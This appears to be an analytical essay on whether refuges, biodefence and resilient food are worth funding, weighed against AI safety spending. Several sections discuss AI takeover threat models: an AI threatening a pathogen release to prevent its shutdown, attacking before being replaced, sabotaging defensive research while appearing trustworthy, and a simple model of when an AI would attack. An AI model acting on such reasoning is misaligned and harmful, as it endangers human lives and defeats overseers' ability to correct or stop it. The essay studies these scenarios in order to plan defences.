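In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that go badly against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. Greenblatt guesses that on average about half of the people then living would die, and that in about a quarter of cases every human would die within 300 years of the takeover.

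Industrial growth accounts for about 15 percentage points of that quarter. Greenblatt thinks it 85 percent likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared a little or because another powerful party, perhaps an alien civilisation, would reward it. That motive might not be enough if the AI were impatient, were racing against others, or never got round to such a minor goal. Killing during the takeover adds about 5 points, and an active wish to kill people, or to alter them beyond recognition, adds about 4. Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One reader found the reasoning sensible but gave only a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AI would care even slightly.

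Yudkowsky and Soares have two replies. The first is that an AI won't necessarily keep humans alive just because it easily could. Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive, which is trivial for an AI that harvests stars, but humans could easily feed the nearest anthill and few do. The second, from *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, is that an AI that cared slightly might care about the wrong thing. It might edit people to suit its tastes, or keep them in a small artificial world governed for ever by the values of the 2020s. Soares thinks getting an AI to care a tiny bit in the right way is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

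I find the first reply weaker than the second.

Most people have no feelings about the anthill, but developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for helping humans, so an AI could plausibly have some slight concern for people. It is much less clear whether that concern would lead to a life anyone wanted.

An AI's self-interest could also keep people alive. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a huge gap in strength "are not enough to guarantee catastrophe". It starts from a world where people can punish the AI, then weakens their position until they face an AI with no rivals and no long-term stake in humanity. In one case in between, several AIs compete for what people produce, which protects people only while they produce something the AIs want. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relies instead on slight concern for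 humanity, and expects a dominant AI to let people live on a small allotment while keeping control permanently.

None of this adds much to the case for refuges. An AI that chose to preserve humanity could do so without them. Greenblatt imagines one that boils the oceans but keeps people alive in a shelter of its own. Refuges would matter most if the AI killed nearly everyone while taking power but did not then hunt the survivors or make the planet uninhabitable.

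### Could it manage without human industry?

An AI that killed everyone too early might not last long itself. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that power stations need human operators and that the specialised chips AI runs on last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. An AI could practise all this beforehand, but people would be more likely to notice it making chips than lying about its goals.

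The occupants of a refuge would have to hide from a self-sufficient AI for ever, but if the AI weren't self-sufficient, they might only have to outlast its machines. That could still take years, far longer than the food in the Swiss bunkers would last.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could maintain and expand their own factories, mines and power plants if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10 percent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough software, and that AI trained on factory work could learn the missing skills. Lee expects problems with robot hands, repairs and cost. He points to sidewalk delivery robots, which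 seemed ready to spread everywhere but hadn't done so six years later.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI would need in the meantime. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand could handle the tasks robots couldn't, while Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, scattered across mines, forests and cable routes. If Lee is right, an AI would have a strong reason to keep a large population alive and obedient. That would delay extinction but leave people disempowered in a particularly unpleasant way.

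### Would survivors matter to it?

Soares gives one reason for an AI to kill people who have nothing it needs. People who have built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first, and killing them would be easier than watching them all.

That is a good reason to worry about a surviving industrial country. It applies less to a hundred people in a mine, who could hardly make advanced chips. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a page on the educational site AISafety.info, reports a similar point from participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise. They thought an AI might leave remote populations alone because such groups would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild. The page replies that the AI's industry would eventually kill them anyway. Refuges face a further difficulty because they exist to help civilisation rebuild,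 and the more a refuge succeeded, the more reason the AI would have to attack it.

Christiano doubts that a very powerful AI would need to worry even then. It could keep humanity's chance of seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion by spending less than a trillionth of its resources on security. Survivors might live for as long as the AI tolerated them, with no prospect of regaining control.

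People would pose a greater threat to a weaker AI, and Christiano and Greenblatt both think such an AI would be more likely to kill large numbers of them to win or keep power. But it would be worse at finding people and more likely to depend on human-run power stations and chip factories. The overkill argument is therefore least convincing for the AIs with the most practical reason to attack.

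## The case that survival measures would deter or weaken an AI attack

An AI that still had reason to fear people would want a weapon it could make without an army or a large factory. Disease is the obvious candidate, partly because it can't infect an AI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led biosecurity grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, said in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that states have a strong reason to avoid contagious weapons, because releasing one could kill their own people. The Soviet Union put a lot of money into smallpox anyway. An AI wouldn't have that worry, and might gamble on "knocking down humanity" with a pathogen and rebuilding afterwards. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that an AI might only have to threaten a release to stop people from shutting it down.

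Snyder-Beattie replied that defences against disease could make such weapons less appealing to future AI systems. This is deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. The title of a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), suggests that the idea has some acceptance in US biosecurity policy.

The better-known kind of deterrence threatens retaliation. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that this would work as well on an AI as it does on people. Developers constantly create and delete copies of a system during training, so the trained system may not care much whether any one copy survives. It could accept a mutually destructive war if some copies and the means to rebuild survived. Deterring an AI would therefore depend more on denial.

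### Whether a defender can win

On cost alone, biological attackers have a large advantage over defenders. Snyder-Beattie points out that the United States spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after the September 2001 attacks, while one postdoctoral researcher made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, or roughly one ten-thousandth as much.

But Snyder-Beattie also asks whether a defender who is willing to pay can succeed at all. If an attacker and a defender can both release whatever they like into a box with one person inside, the person probably dies. If ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker can infect only the first, the defender can wall off the other nine. Real populations are more like the ten boxes. A microbe can't get through a wall or a good filter, and it is too small to protect itself from heat, ultraviolet light or disinfectant.

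Shulman (2020), in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, argued that defence could win almost completely, with cheap genetic sequencing to detect any new organism and filtered, sterilised buildings to keep it out. The essay is about natural pandemics and human weapons, and doesn't discuss deterring an AI. Laboratories at the highest biosafety level cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot, roughly what homes cost in San Francisco. Shulman guesses that some rich countries could live behind such barriers if they had years of warning and mobilised as they did for the Second World War, but doubts that any would do so for a speculative threat. Advanced AI and robots might eventually make the world rich enough to build these protections routinely, but a dangerous AI might already exist by then, so deterrence would have to rely on cheaper measures such as stockpiled respirators.

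### An attack that would probably fail

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast with an ending in which everyone dies. In that ending, an AI releases a dozen slow-acting pathogens in major cities in 2030, waits until nearly everyone carries them, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

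Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that such a clean victory is unlikely in a world with the technology that the scenario assumes. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, guesses that better air quality could cut transmission fourfold, quick warnings to infected people threefold, and a general boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, so a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to fifteen others would reach fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would shrink. The numbers are rough, and an AI could design a pathogen with these defences in mind. But Buterin argues that people need only create "a high probability of an attack even partially failing", which might discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position.

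The position matters a great deal. Suppose the AI values control of the world at 1 and a failed attack at 0. Let q be the attack's chance of success, and let w be what the AI expects if it holds back, including any chance of taking control later. An AI that simply picks the better option attacks when

q > w

Suppose that defences lower q from 0.95 to 0.85, and that an AI has a w of 0.9 because it already has money, influence and people's trust. It would attack before the change but not after. Fairly weak defences are enough in this case because the AI has so much to lose. An AI that expects to be deleted next month might have a w of 0.05. It would attack even if defences cut its chance of success to 10 percent.

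In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt describes why an AI might make a risky early bid for power. It might expect its developers to replace it with a newer model that has different goals, or expect people to get better at detecting misaligned systems soon, or just be impatient. In one version, the AI escapes, builds some industry of its own and releases pathogens that kill most people. Greenblatt thinks this could be technically feasible for systems only about as capable as humans but fast and very well coordinated. The AI would still need robots or human helpers to maintain its equipment.

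AIs with these motives have a low w, so they are the hardest to deter. Survival measures could still make their attacks fail. That would be valuable, but it is defence rather than deterrence, and people would have to live through the attack.

### A threat that people could refuse

Shulman's 2023 interview contains the fullest account of the threat. Biological weapons depend less on heavy equipment, such as centrifuges and uranium mines, than any other weapons of mass destruction. An AI that could kill most people with a pathogen would therefore be "playing at the level of the superpowers", even if it controlled no territory. If people discovered that it was misbehaving and wanted to destroy its data centres, they would have to decide whether to risk their own lives and those of most of their fellow citizens.

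Patel objected that a government should prefer even a terrible death toll to permanent loss of control. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing between near-certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true, and that many would take the promise. The AI would then use the time to build robots and industry that could run without people. Shulman calls the threat a starting bargaining position. It wouldn't give the AI control of the world by itself, but it would hold off many of the countermeasures that could still work.

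A well-protected country would have less reason to give in to blackmail. If its leaders expected refusal to kill 80 percent of the population, they might well yield. If they expected it to kill 1 percent, they might decide that obedience was worse. But in a country of 100 million, 1 percent is a million people, a loss few governments would find easy to accept. Defences good enough to prevent extinction might therefore be too weak to stop blackmail.

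Shulman also describes a more selective threat, in which the AI could release a pathogen that kills after a delay and give the treatment only to those who surrender. Whole states might submit as they watched others die. Protection that people already had at home would weaken this threat, since they wouldn't need the AI's permission to use it.

How well an AI's threat to use a biological weapon works depends on whether people believe it. Snyder-Beattie notes that biological weapons make unreliable deterrents because it is hard to test how they would behave in the wild. An AI would have the same trouble proving that its weapon worked. Patel imagined a harmless demonstration, an agent that turns everybody blue. That would be alarming, but if masks and filters kept most people from turning blue, it would also show that the threat was weaker than the AI had said.

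### Survivors who can fight back

Snyder-Beattie's plan for a severe pandemic is mainly meant to give scientists time to develop treatments, by using respirators and cleaner buildings to keep essential workers alive and society running. Against an AI, that time would let people strike back. After a failed attack, they would know the AI was hostile and would still have engineers, soldiers and electricity. The large data centres it ran on would be easy to identify. Shulman says this would make the earliest phases the most dangerous for the AI, and he expects an AI to prefer secrecy if possible.

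The argument for deterrence is much stronger for some survival measures than for others. Protecting and feeding millions of workers might affect an AI's decision to attack, but a small refuge hardly would unless the AI wanted literally everyone dead. Deterrence also works only if the AI knows about the defences, whereas a refuge from a hostile AI depends on secrecy.

Shulman thinks an insurgency would be hopeless once an AI had military control, since it could watch everyone through billions of phones and use satellites to find anyone who went without one. Kokotajlo (2025) argues in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that even if France had a power grid no AI could hack, it would still have to beat a robot army built by the combined industries of the United States and China. He agrees that defences might prevent a single decisive strike and that a real conflict would probably be messier than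 the one in the AI 2027 scenario, but he still expects the AI to win the war.

### Defences that the AI doesn't control

Buterin argues that defence can succeed only under three conditions. First, physical security, including defences against disease and drones, must be run by local authorities that the dominant AI does not control. Second, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. Third, it must not have so much influence over what people read and hear that nobody wants to defend themselves.

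A respirator meets the condition about hacking because it contains no software. A network of disease sensors might not, and people need some warning of this kind to know when to put their respirators on. If an AI could stop the sensors from reporting an outbreak for a few weeks, even a very large stockpile of respirators might not protect people. Computer-controlled ventilation is also vulnerable to hacking.

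Buterin acknowledges that he is unusually hopeful about computer security. If developers have AI tools that find flaws as well as an attacker's do, they can fix the flaws before releasing the software. In the short term, though, an attacker that alone had a superhuman tool for finding flaws would find many. Buterin similarly argues that people should counter propaganda with their own AI systems, which would be loyal to them and help them judge what they read. Kokotajlo replies that in the ending of *AI 2027* where everyone dies, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

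### Another weapon, a later date, or sabotage

How much it helps to block one weapon depends on how much worse the AI's next best option is. If a pandemic would succeed 70 percent of the time and another plan would succeed 65 percent of the time, perfect protection against disease would lower the AI's chances by only 5 percentage points. If the other plan would succeed only 20 percent of the time, the same protection would lower them by 50 points. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

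Abram Demski, replying to Kokotajlo's post, expects a superintelligence to find a better method than any people could describe in advance. Another reader, Viliam, suggests that it would attack in several ways at once, using disease, poisoned water, hijacked appliances and drones. Buterin concedes that his biological defences don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones, but says neither could kill everyone as suddenly and cleanly as the attack in *AI 2027*. Shulman's point about equipment gives some reason to think that a weaker AI would have fewer good alternatives, because it would lack the factories to make drones. It might still try to start a war between states that already have nuclear weapons.

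An AI could also wait for people to give it everything it needs, which Greenblatt thinks is the most plausible route to a takeover. In his account, AIs cure diseases, expand industry and appear trustworthy, and they act against people only once they run the armies and factories, if they need to at all. Shulman describes a similar course, in which humans build the robots that later refuse their orders. Stockpiled masks would not stop this, and if they deterred an early attack, they might make people overconfident.

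Delay still has some value. Greenblatt hopes that people can use the time to improve their safeguards faster than AI systems improve their chances of taking over. If they do, a hostile AI would have to act early, when people might still catch and stop it, or lose its opportunity. By the same logic, building defences slowly and in public could be dangerous. If a government announced that its stockpile would be ready in two years, an AI whose plan depended on a pandemic might attack within one.

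Kokotajlo's main objection is that the AI would interfere with the defences before it attacked. In the ending where everyone dies, all the most capable systems are misaligned, and companies rely on them for research. The systems could make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thinks people might notice. A company could ask human experts for their fifty best ideas and compare them with the AI's list. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would agree on what the evidence meant, but conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences built.

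Sabotage of this kind is a serious problem for Buterin's more futuristic proposals, such as a wearable device that prints and injects treatments, because an AI would have to invent them. It is less of a problem for masks and air filters, which people already know how to make. To stop a government from buying them, an AI would have to work through politics, by making the spending look foolish. That might take little effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in the same discussion that societies seldom build defences quickly even after a disaster, citing the response to Covid-19.

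### Which AI systems this covers

The argument applies to an AI that is good enough at biology to cause a global pandemic but not strong enough to defeat a functioning society. The AI must also have a goal that a failed attack would put at risk, and estimate its chances of success reasonably well. An overconfident AI might attack no matter what people had stockpiled.

The argument that survival measures would deter or weaken an attack doesn't apply to the AI in the overkill argument, which could ignore the respirators and take the planet apart, or to systems that gain control because people keep handing it to them. It applies only partly to a cornered AI. Survival measures might defeat that AI's attack or make its threats easier to refuse, but they probably wouldn't stop it from trying.

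The value of these measures depends on how long a pandemic remains the best weapon available to AI systems. Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that slower progress would leave more time to build defences, but they disagree about how large a lead would let a hostile AI win. Kokotajlo fears that people with a trustworthy AI would lose if it were even six months behind a hostile one. Davidson thinks they could cope, because even a superintelligence would need years to build large-scale physical infrastructure.

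## The case that the money would do more elsewhere

A survival measure that works can still be a poor use of money, because it may never be needed or because enough people may survive without it. According to Beckstead, a refuge makes a difference only if a catastrophe happens, its occupants survive and the recovery depends on them. If the chances of these were 10 percent, 50 percent and 2 percent, the refuge would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a difference.

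Beckstead takes the disasters other writers have proposed and asks whether, if each one happened, the occupants would survive and be essential. He doesn't estimate how likely any of the disasters is.

| Beckstead's verdict | Disasters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Hostile AI, alien invasion, self-replicating nanomachines, some physics accidents, the shutdown of a simulated universe | The occupants die too |
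| Too mild | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Enough people and resources survive anyway |
| Too long-lasting | Climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | The damage is still there when the occupants come out |
| Possible, but doubtful | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | Refuge occupants might be the only survivors |
| Most promising | Famine after a nuclear war, eruption or asteroid impact; social collapse | Isolation or good organisation might help |

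### The disasters that remain

A refuge would be most valuable if everyone outside it died, but Beckstead finds only two disasters in which that is plausible. One is a pandemic that somebody designed to kill all humans. To do so, it would have to reach more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples, who avoid outsiders. An attacker could spray them from crop-dusting planes or engineer a disease that animals carry, but either would take a special effort. Even if these peoples survived, refuge occupants might be the only survivors able to rebuild an industrial society. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that industrial technology grew out of a particular European culture of science and might never have appeared without it. If so, people who knew that culture would have a better chance of rebuilding than people who had never wanted modern technology, though they could still fail.

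The other is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread radioactive cobalt-60 around the world. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years, so about 2 percent would remain after thirty years. Occupants might have to stay underground for decades, but most existing shelters hold no more than about a year of food. Nobody is publicly known to have built such a bomb, and according to a 1950 analysis, the cobalt probably would not spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

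In a famine, a refuge's food would add very little to the world's grain, livestock and fish, but it could be kept secret. Secrecy could matter if there was enough food to keep some people alive until harvests returned, but not everyone. Fighting or equal sharing could use up the food outside too soon, while a hidden group kept its own supply. Beckstead admits that this could happen but points out that an armed gang that seized a grain elevator might survive in the same way.

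Beckstead expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive a social collapse, which would be over 800,000 people today. Many would be farmers or hunters, and most buildings, mines and tools would remain. A refuge could add little to any of this. But its occupants might be the only group with food, equipment and the right skills in one place and a plan for using them, and he thinks this possibility deserves more study.

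Jebari would answer that a refuge also protects against disasters nobody has thought of. Beckstead replies that refuges do badly against nearly every disaster on the list, so we should expect them to do badly against unknown ones too. This is a reasonable starting guess but fairly weak evidence, since the list contains only disasters that people were able to imagine. Beckstead also leaves out compound disasters, such as an engineered pandemic followed by an asteroid impact, because two independent catastrophes are very unlikely to coincide. That reasoning doesn't apply to catastrophes that cause one another, and AI could plausibly contribute to several at once.

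### The survivors who exist already

A new refuge is worth only what it adds to the protection people already have. Beckstead counts submarines as part of that protection, along with the Swiss and American bunkers. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014. Their crews typically numbered more than a hundred and could stay underwater for over ninety days. Private companies also sell shelters. Radius Engineering said its shelters could support between 8 and 200 adults for six months to five years, and that about 10,000 people on three continents had access to one. Vivos had received 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by late 2012.

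None of these groups is a complete substitute for a refuge. A submarine crew that surfaced after three months would face the start of a famine, and navies long kept women off submarines, so the crew might be unable to have children. Isolated peoples can feed themselves without industry, but perhaps not through years of cold. Beckstead argues that these groups have different weaknesses, so a disaster that killed all of them would probably be bad enough to kill the people in a refuge too.

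He ends by guessing that money would do more in ordinary biosecurity and nuclear security, in adding to the skills, equipment and food available after a catastrophe, or in testing ways to increase food production quickly. He says he hasn't argued for this in detail. Only the first of these is prevention in the usual sense. The others are survival measures, so the paper is an argument against specially built refuges and, for some purposes, in favour of resilient food.

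### Measures that get more use

A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible has a further reason to favour prevention and early response. Prevention is useful against every threat, while the last layer, resilience, matters only when the others have failed. If a danger has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of becoming global, resilience will be needed in 2 percent of cases. It would have to save fifty times as many lives per use to match a measure that helped every time. Grilo's ranking of the layers also puts resilience last.

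This is a strong argument against a refuge for a hundred people, which can save at most a hundred lives however bad the disaster is. It is much weaker against measures that would protect billions. A global catastrophe could easily kill more than fifty times as many people as a contained one, as Hanson's curve for war deaths suggests. A measure needed in only one of fifty crises could therefore still save the most lives.

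### Whether protection makes people careless

Survival measures could also make disasters more likely. People tend to take less care when others will bear the consequences, or when they are protected from part of the danger, which economists call moral hazard. This is a particular worry with private shelters, because the people who can afford them are often the people whose decisions matter. By 2010 Radius had built 1,100 shelters, about a third of them in the Washington, DC area. A politician, general or technology executive who expected to survive a catastrophe would have less personal reason to prevent one. That confidence would probably be misplaced if the catastrophe were a hostile AI, but it could still affect decisions beforehand.

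Shelters may only slightly weaken the motive to prevent a disaster, because somebody who survives a nuclear war in a bunker still loses their business, their country and nearly everyone they know. A public programme that protected everyone would also leave leaders no safer than anyone else.

A related worry about food for a nuclear winter is that governments would keep more nuclear weapons if a war no longer threatened to starve the rest of the world. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) tries to estimate the size of this effect from the end of the Cold War. When scientists began to warn of nuclear winter in the 1980s, the expected death toll of a large war rose about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Mikhail Gorbachev later gave those warnings as one reason for cutting the Soviet arsenal. Arsenals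 fell by about 20 percent before the Cold War ended, which might have reduced the damage from a war by 10 percent, since the first weapons cut would have hit less populated places. A rise of roughly 1,000 percent in expected harm therefore produced a 10 percent fall in destructive power, so by this estimate moral hazard would cancel about 1 percent of the benefit of a food programme.

That is only one episode, and it had several other causes, including the Soviet Union's financial trouble. It also concerns how leaders respond to deaths in other countries. They might respond more strongly to a change in their own chance of survival, so the estimate offers little reassurance about private bunkers.

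### A calculation in favour of food

Moral hazard is a minor factor in whether the money would do more elsewhere. Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed everyone when normal farming or industry fails. He and his co-authors asked whether resilient food could compete with AI safety research, which many people concerned about extinction regard as the top priority.

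They measured both by the share of humanity's long-term potential that a dollar would protect. A catastrophe can destroy that potential by causing extinction or a permanent collapse, or by leaving the survivors with worse values and institutions. Nobody knows these quantities precisely, so the team used a Monte Carlo model, which picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The model's "confidence" that food is the better buy is the share of runs in which food does better than AI safety.

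The team built two versions of the food model. One relied partly on a survey of researchers, and co-author Anders Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. The two versions' average values for a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia were as follows.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war each year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in a war | 42% | 7% |
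| Share of that loss a food programme would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |

The figures for war come from an earlier analysis of false alarms and from the decades without a nuclear war. They leave out several routes to war, including any that involve China. Both versions also cover smaller shocks that suddenly remove about 10 percent of the world's food, such as a regional nuclear war or simultaneous crop failures on several continents.

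The AI half of the model assumes that AI will destroy about 5 percent of humanity's long-term potential, on average, over the coming century. It also assumes that there will be about 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive, each costing $6 million over a career, and that doubling their total work would prevent another 3 percent of the bad outcomes.

A rough calculation with these averages shows why food does so well. The survey version implies about a 12 percent chance of nuclear war over twenty years. Multiplying this by the 42 percent loss and the 30 percent of it that food would prevent gives a benefit of 1.5 percent of humanity's potential, for $80 million. Doubling the AI safety work would cost $3 billion and save 3 percent of 5 percent, or 0.15 percent. The full model gives a better result for AI safety, partly because it assumes that each new researcher attracts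 others, but food still does better.

| Dollar spent on food | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 98% confidence, 400 times the value | 99%, 100 times |
| The average dollar of the programme | 92%, 20 times | 97%, 10 times |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 84%, 6 times | 93%, 3 or 4 times |

The advantage shrinks as spending rises because the team assumed the cheapest and most useful work is done first. They compared every figure with AI safety spending after the field had spent $3 billion, when its best opportunities would be gone.

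Some of the case for food preparedness doesn't depend on future generations. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that preparing for 10 percent food shortfalls could save a life for between 20 cents and $400. They put AI safety at $16 to $12,000 per life, and ordinary global health charities at $900 to $7,000.

### The survey and the companion study

ALLFED sent the survey behind these numbers to 32 researchers and got eight replies, two of them from the paper's authors. Four of the eight came from people affiliated with ALLFED. The team acknowledges that this could exaggerate both the harm from nuclear war and the benefit of food research. Sandberg's inputs are a useful check, since he thought a war would do only a sixth as much long-term damage, but they are still one author's opinion.

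Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, had already made a similar comparison for disasters that shut down electricity and industry, such as a solar storm, a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a coordinated cyberattack or an extreme pandemic. They note that people might also cause such a shutdown deliberately to stop an AI that had escaped control. They propose spending about $30 million on backup radio, government plans, and tested instructions for living without industry. About $5 million of that would pay for a radio network of ten large transmitting stations and 4,000 receivers, which would put 80 percent of the world's people within a day's travel of a receiver, without using motor transport.

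For the 30 millionth dollar, one version of this model gave 88 percent confidence that preparation was a better buy than AI safety. The other, which again used Sandberg's inputs, gave about 50 percent. The two versions differ greatly on how much of the long-term harm from a global loss of industry the programme would prevent. A poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference implied 40 percent, while Sandberg's average was 3 percent. There is little evidence to settle the matter, because nobody has tried to restart a society by shortwave radio. Even the direction of moral hazard is unclear here. Governments with a backup plan might do less to protect the grid, but terrorists who wanted to destroy civilisation might be less likely to attack one that could recover.

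### What the reviewers said

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, commissioned three evaluations of the 2022 food study and posted them with the study's preprint, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. The reviewers gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100, and all three thought the subject was important.

The lowest rating came from Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, who objected to using AI safety as the yardstick because a mediocre food programme would look excellent beside a very poor AI programme. The comparison couldn't show whether either was better than doing nothing. Bates also doubted that food companies would do nothing. If resilient food were cheap enough to help poor people when prices rose, somebody could make a lot of money developing it, and charity might not be needed.

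Bates's most serious objection was to the cost estimate. It seemed absurd to Bates that about $86 million could remove some 40 percent of the impact of a nuclear war. The figure appeared to cover inventing the foods but not buying raw materials or spreading the knowledge, and to depend on distribution networks surviving the war. Bates also criticised the paper for giving future costs and benefits the same weight as present ones, which economists rarely do, and thought that either problem might reverse the result. The paper had reported that three to five inputs would have to be pessimistic at once to favour AI safety over food for the next dollar. But this test used only values within the paper's own ranges, which Bates thought could easily be too narrow.

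Anca Hanea, an expert on using specialists' judgements in risk models, gave the highest rating but asked whether food and AI risks were independent. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist and former colleague of Sandberg's, worried that officials would misread "84 percent confidence" as a figure based on an experiment or a historical record.

The authors conceded that their cost estimate was "likely low" and said they had since raised it. If the programme cost ten times as much and achieved the same, the average dollar spent on resilient food would be only twice as valuable as one spent on AI safety in the survey version, and equally valuable in Sandberg's. They defended other choices, arguing that spending before the disaster would make the later response cheaper and that early research would be useful even if the full programme never happened. They also said that Sandberg hadn't seen the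 survey version's inputs before choosing his own, and that they had meant to attract new money to resilient food, not to take it from AI safety.

To answer criticism of their benchmark, the researchers compared food with the least effective grant that Open Philanthropy would still make, and found food about 10,000 times as cost-effective. I expect most readers to be less reassured by this than the researchers were.

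An advantage that large over a professional funder's choices suggests that some of the inputs are too generous. Outside estimates are generally more modest. In a list that ALLFED published, Marie Buhl of the research group Rethink Priorities estimates that a related project would cost about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk it removed, with a range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. At that rate, $100 million would remove about 0.004 points. The 2022 paper's median estimate implies 2 points, or 500 times as much. Grilo guesses that the work saves lives about as cheaply as the top charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, while the research group CEARCH thinks campaigns to change government policy could be about thirty times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell top charity. Nuño Sempere, another evaluator, strongly disagrees with ALLFED's estimates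 but considers the case for an organisation in this area relatively solid.

These evaluations support some spending on resilient food, but not moving money to it from AI safety based on the 2022 model, a step Bates called premature.

### What AI has done to the inputs since 2022

Many people in this debate, including Krueger, now put the danger from AI far above the model's 5 percent. Raising that figure alone to 50 percent would make AI safety ten times as valuable. Spending on it would then do more good than the 100 millionth dollar spent on food in both versions, but not more than the first few dollars, which had an advantage of 100 to 400 times. But people who think the danger is that high often also think the problem is very hard, and if it is, doubling the research might prevent less than 3 percent of the bad outcomes.

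Growth in AI safety funding, by contrast, favors survival measures, because each additional dollar for AI safety does less. The 2022 study put AI safety spending at about $10 million a year. Denkenberger wrote in *ALLFED emergency appeal* (2025) that ALLFED's yearly needs were less than 1 percent of what the effective altruism community was giving to AI safety. If the $800,000 he was asking for was about half a year's budget, that community was giving more than $160 million a year. However, the model already allows for $3 billion of total spending, so the growth lowers the value of AI safety only once the total exceeds that. At $12 billion, a further dollar would be worth a quarter as much as at $3 billion.

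The arrival date of powerful AI may matter more than either. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that food preparations would lose their value at that point, because AI would either destroy humanity or provide much better protection. If it arrived in five years, the useful life of the preparations would fall from 20 years to 5 in the survey version and from 75 to 5 in Sandberg's. The average dollar spent on food preparations would still be five times as cost-effective as AI safety spending in the survey version, but less cost-effective in Sandberg's.

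Both studies treated AI and the other disasters as independent, which now looks like their least realistic assumption. Denkenberger argues that AI could make nuclear war, engineered pandemics and attacks on infrastructure more likely, so resilience is worth paying for even if powerful AI is close. If AI doubled the yearly chance of nuclear war, the benefit of preparing for one would also double, even enough to offset halving the time in which the preparations were useful. But nobody has a reliable figure for how much AI raises the chance of war, and a food programme would do nothing about the AI itself.

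Denkenberger's current claim is more modest than the 2022 result. He says that AI safety should get more money in total, but that at recent funding levels an extra dollar for resilience is "competitive" with one for AI safety. This is easier to defend because it relies on how little anyone spends on resilience, and doesn't require every dollar of a $100 million programme to do more good than a dollar spent on AI research.

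### ALLFED's loss of funding

The Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied most of ALLFED's money for years and had given it nearly $1.3 million by June 2022. At the end of 2024, the fund told ALLFED that it would give much less because its priorities had shifted towards AI safety. ALLFED asked the public for $800,000 to avoid cutting half its budget. Open Philanthropy, which had never funded ALLFED, considered the appeal and decided that it didn't fit any of its programmes.

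The appeal didn't prevent the cuts. ALLFED (2025) reported in November that it had halved its budget and reduced its team in June, though it had also started a project on US policy with money from Longview Philanthropy. In a second appeal that month, ALLFED said it needed about $400,000, beyond what it expected from major funders, to keep its core staff and most important projects going for a year. For single projects, it wanted $80,000 to plan how to keep vital industries running in an extreme pandemic and $100,000 to grow crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions.

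The portfolio argument for a last layer of defence needs evidence that resilience gets little money. These appeals are some evidence of this, although they come from an organisation asking for donations. They don't show that the funders were wrong, because a funder who expects powerful AI within a few years and doubts that food research would be ready in time could reasonably have made the same cuts.

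ALLFED was still operating in 2026. The EA Forum's *ALLFED* page lists a January advertisement for a chief executive and a June post by Denkenberger on how pandemics spread across borders.

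## Could an AI-driven catastrophe kill everyone?

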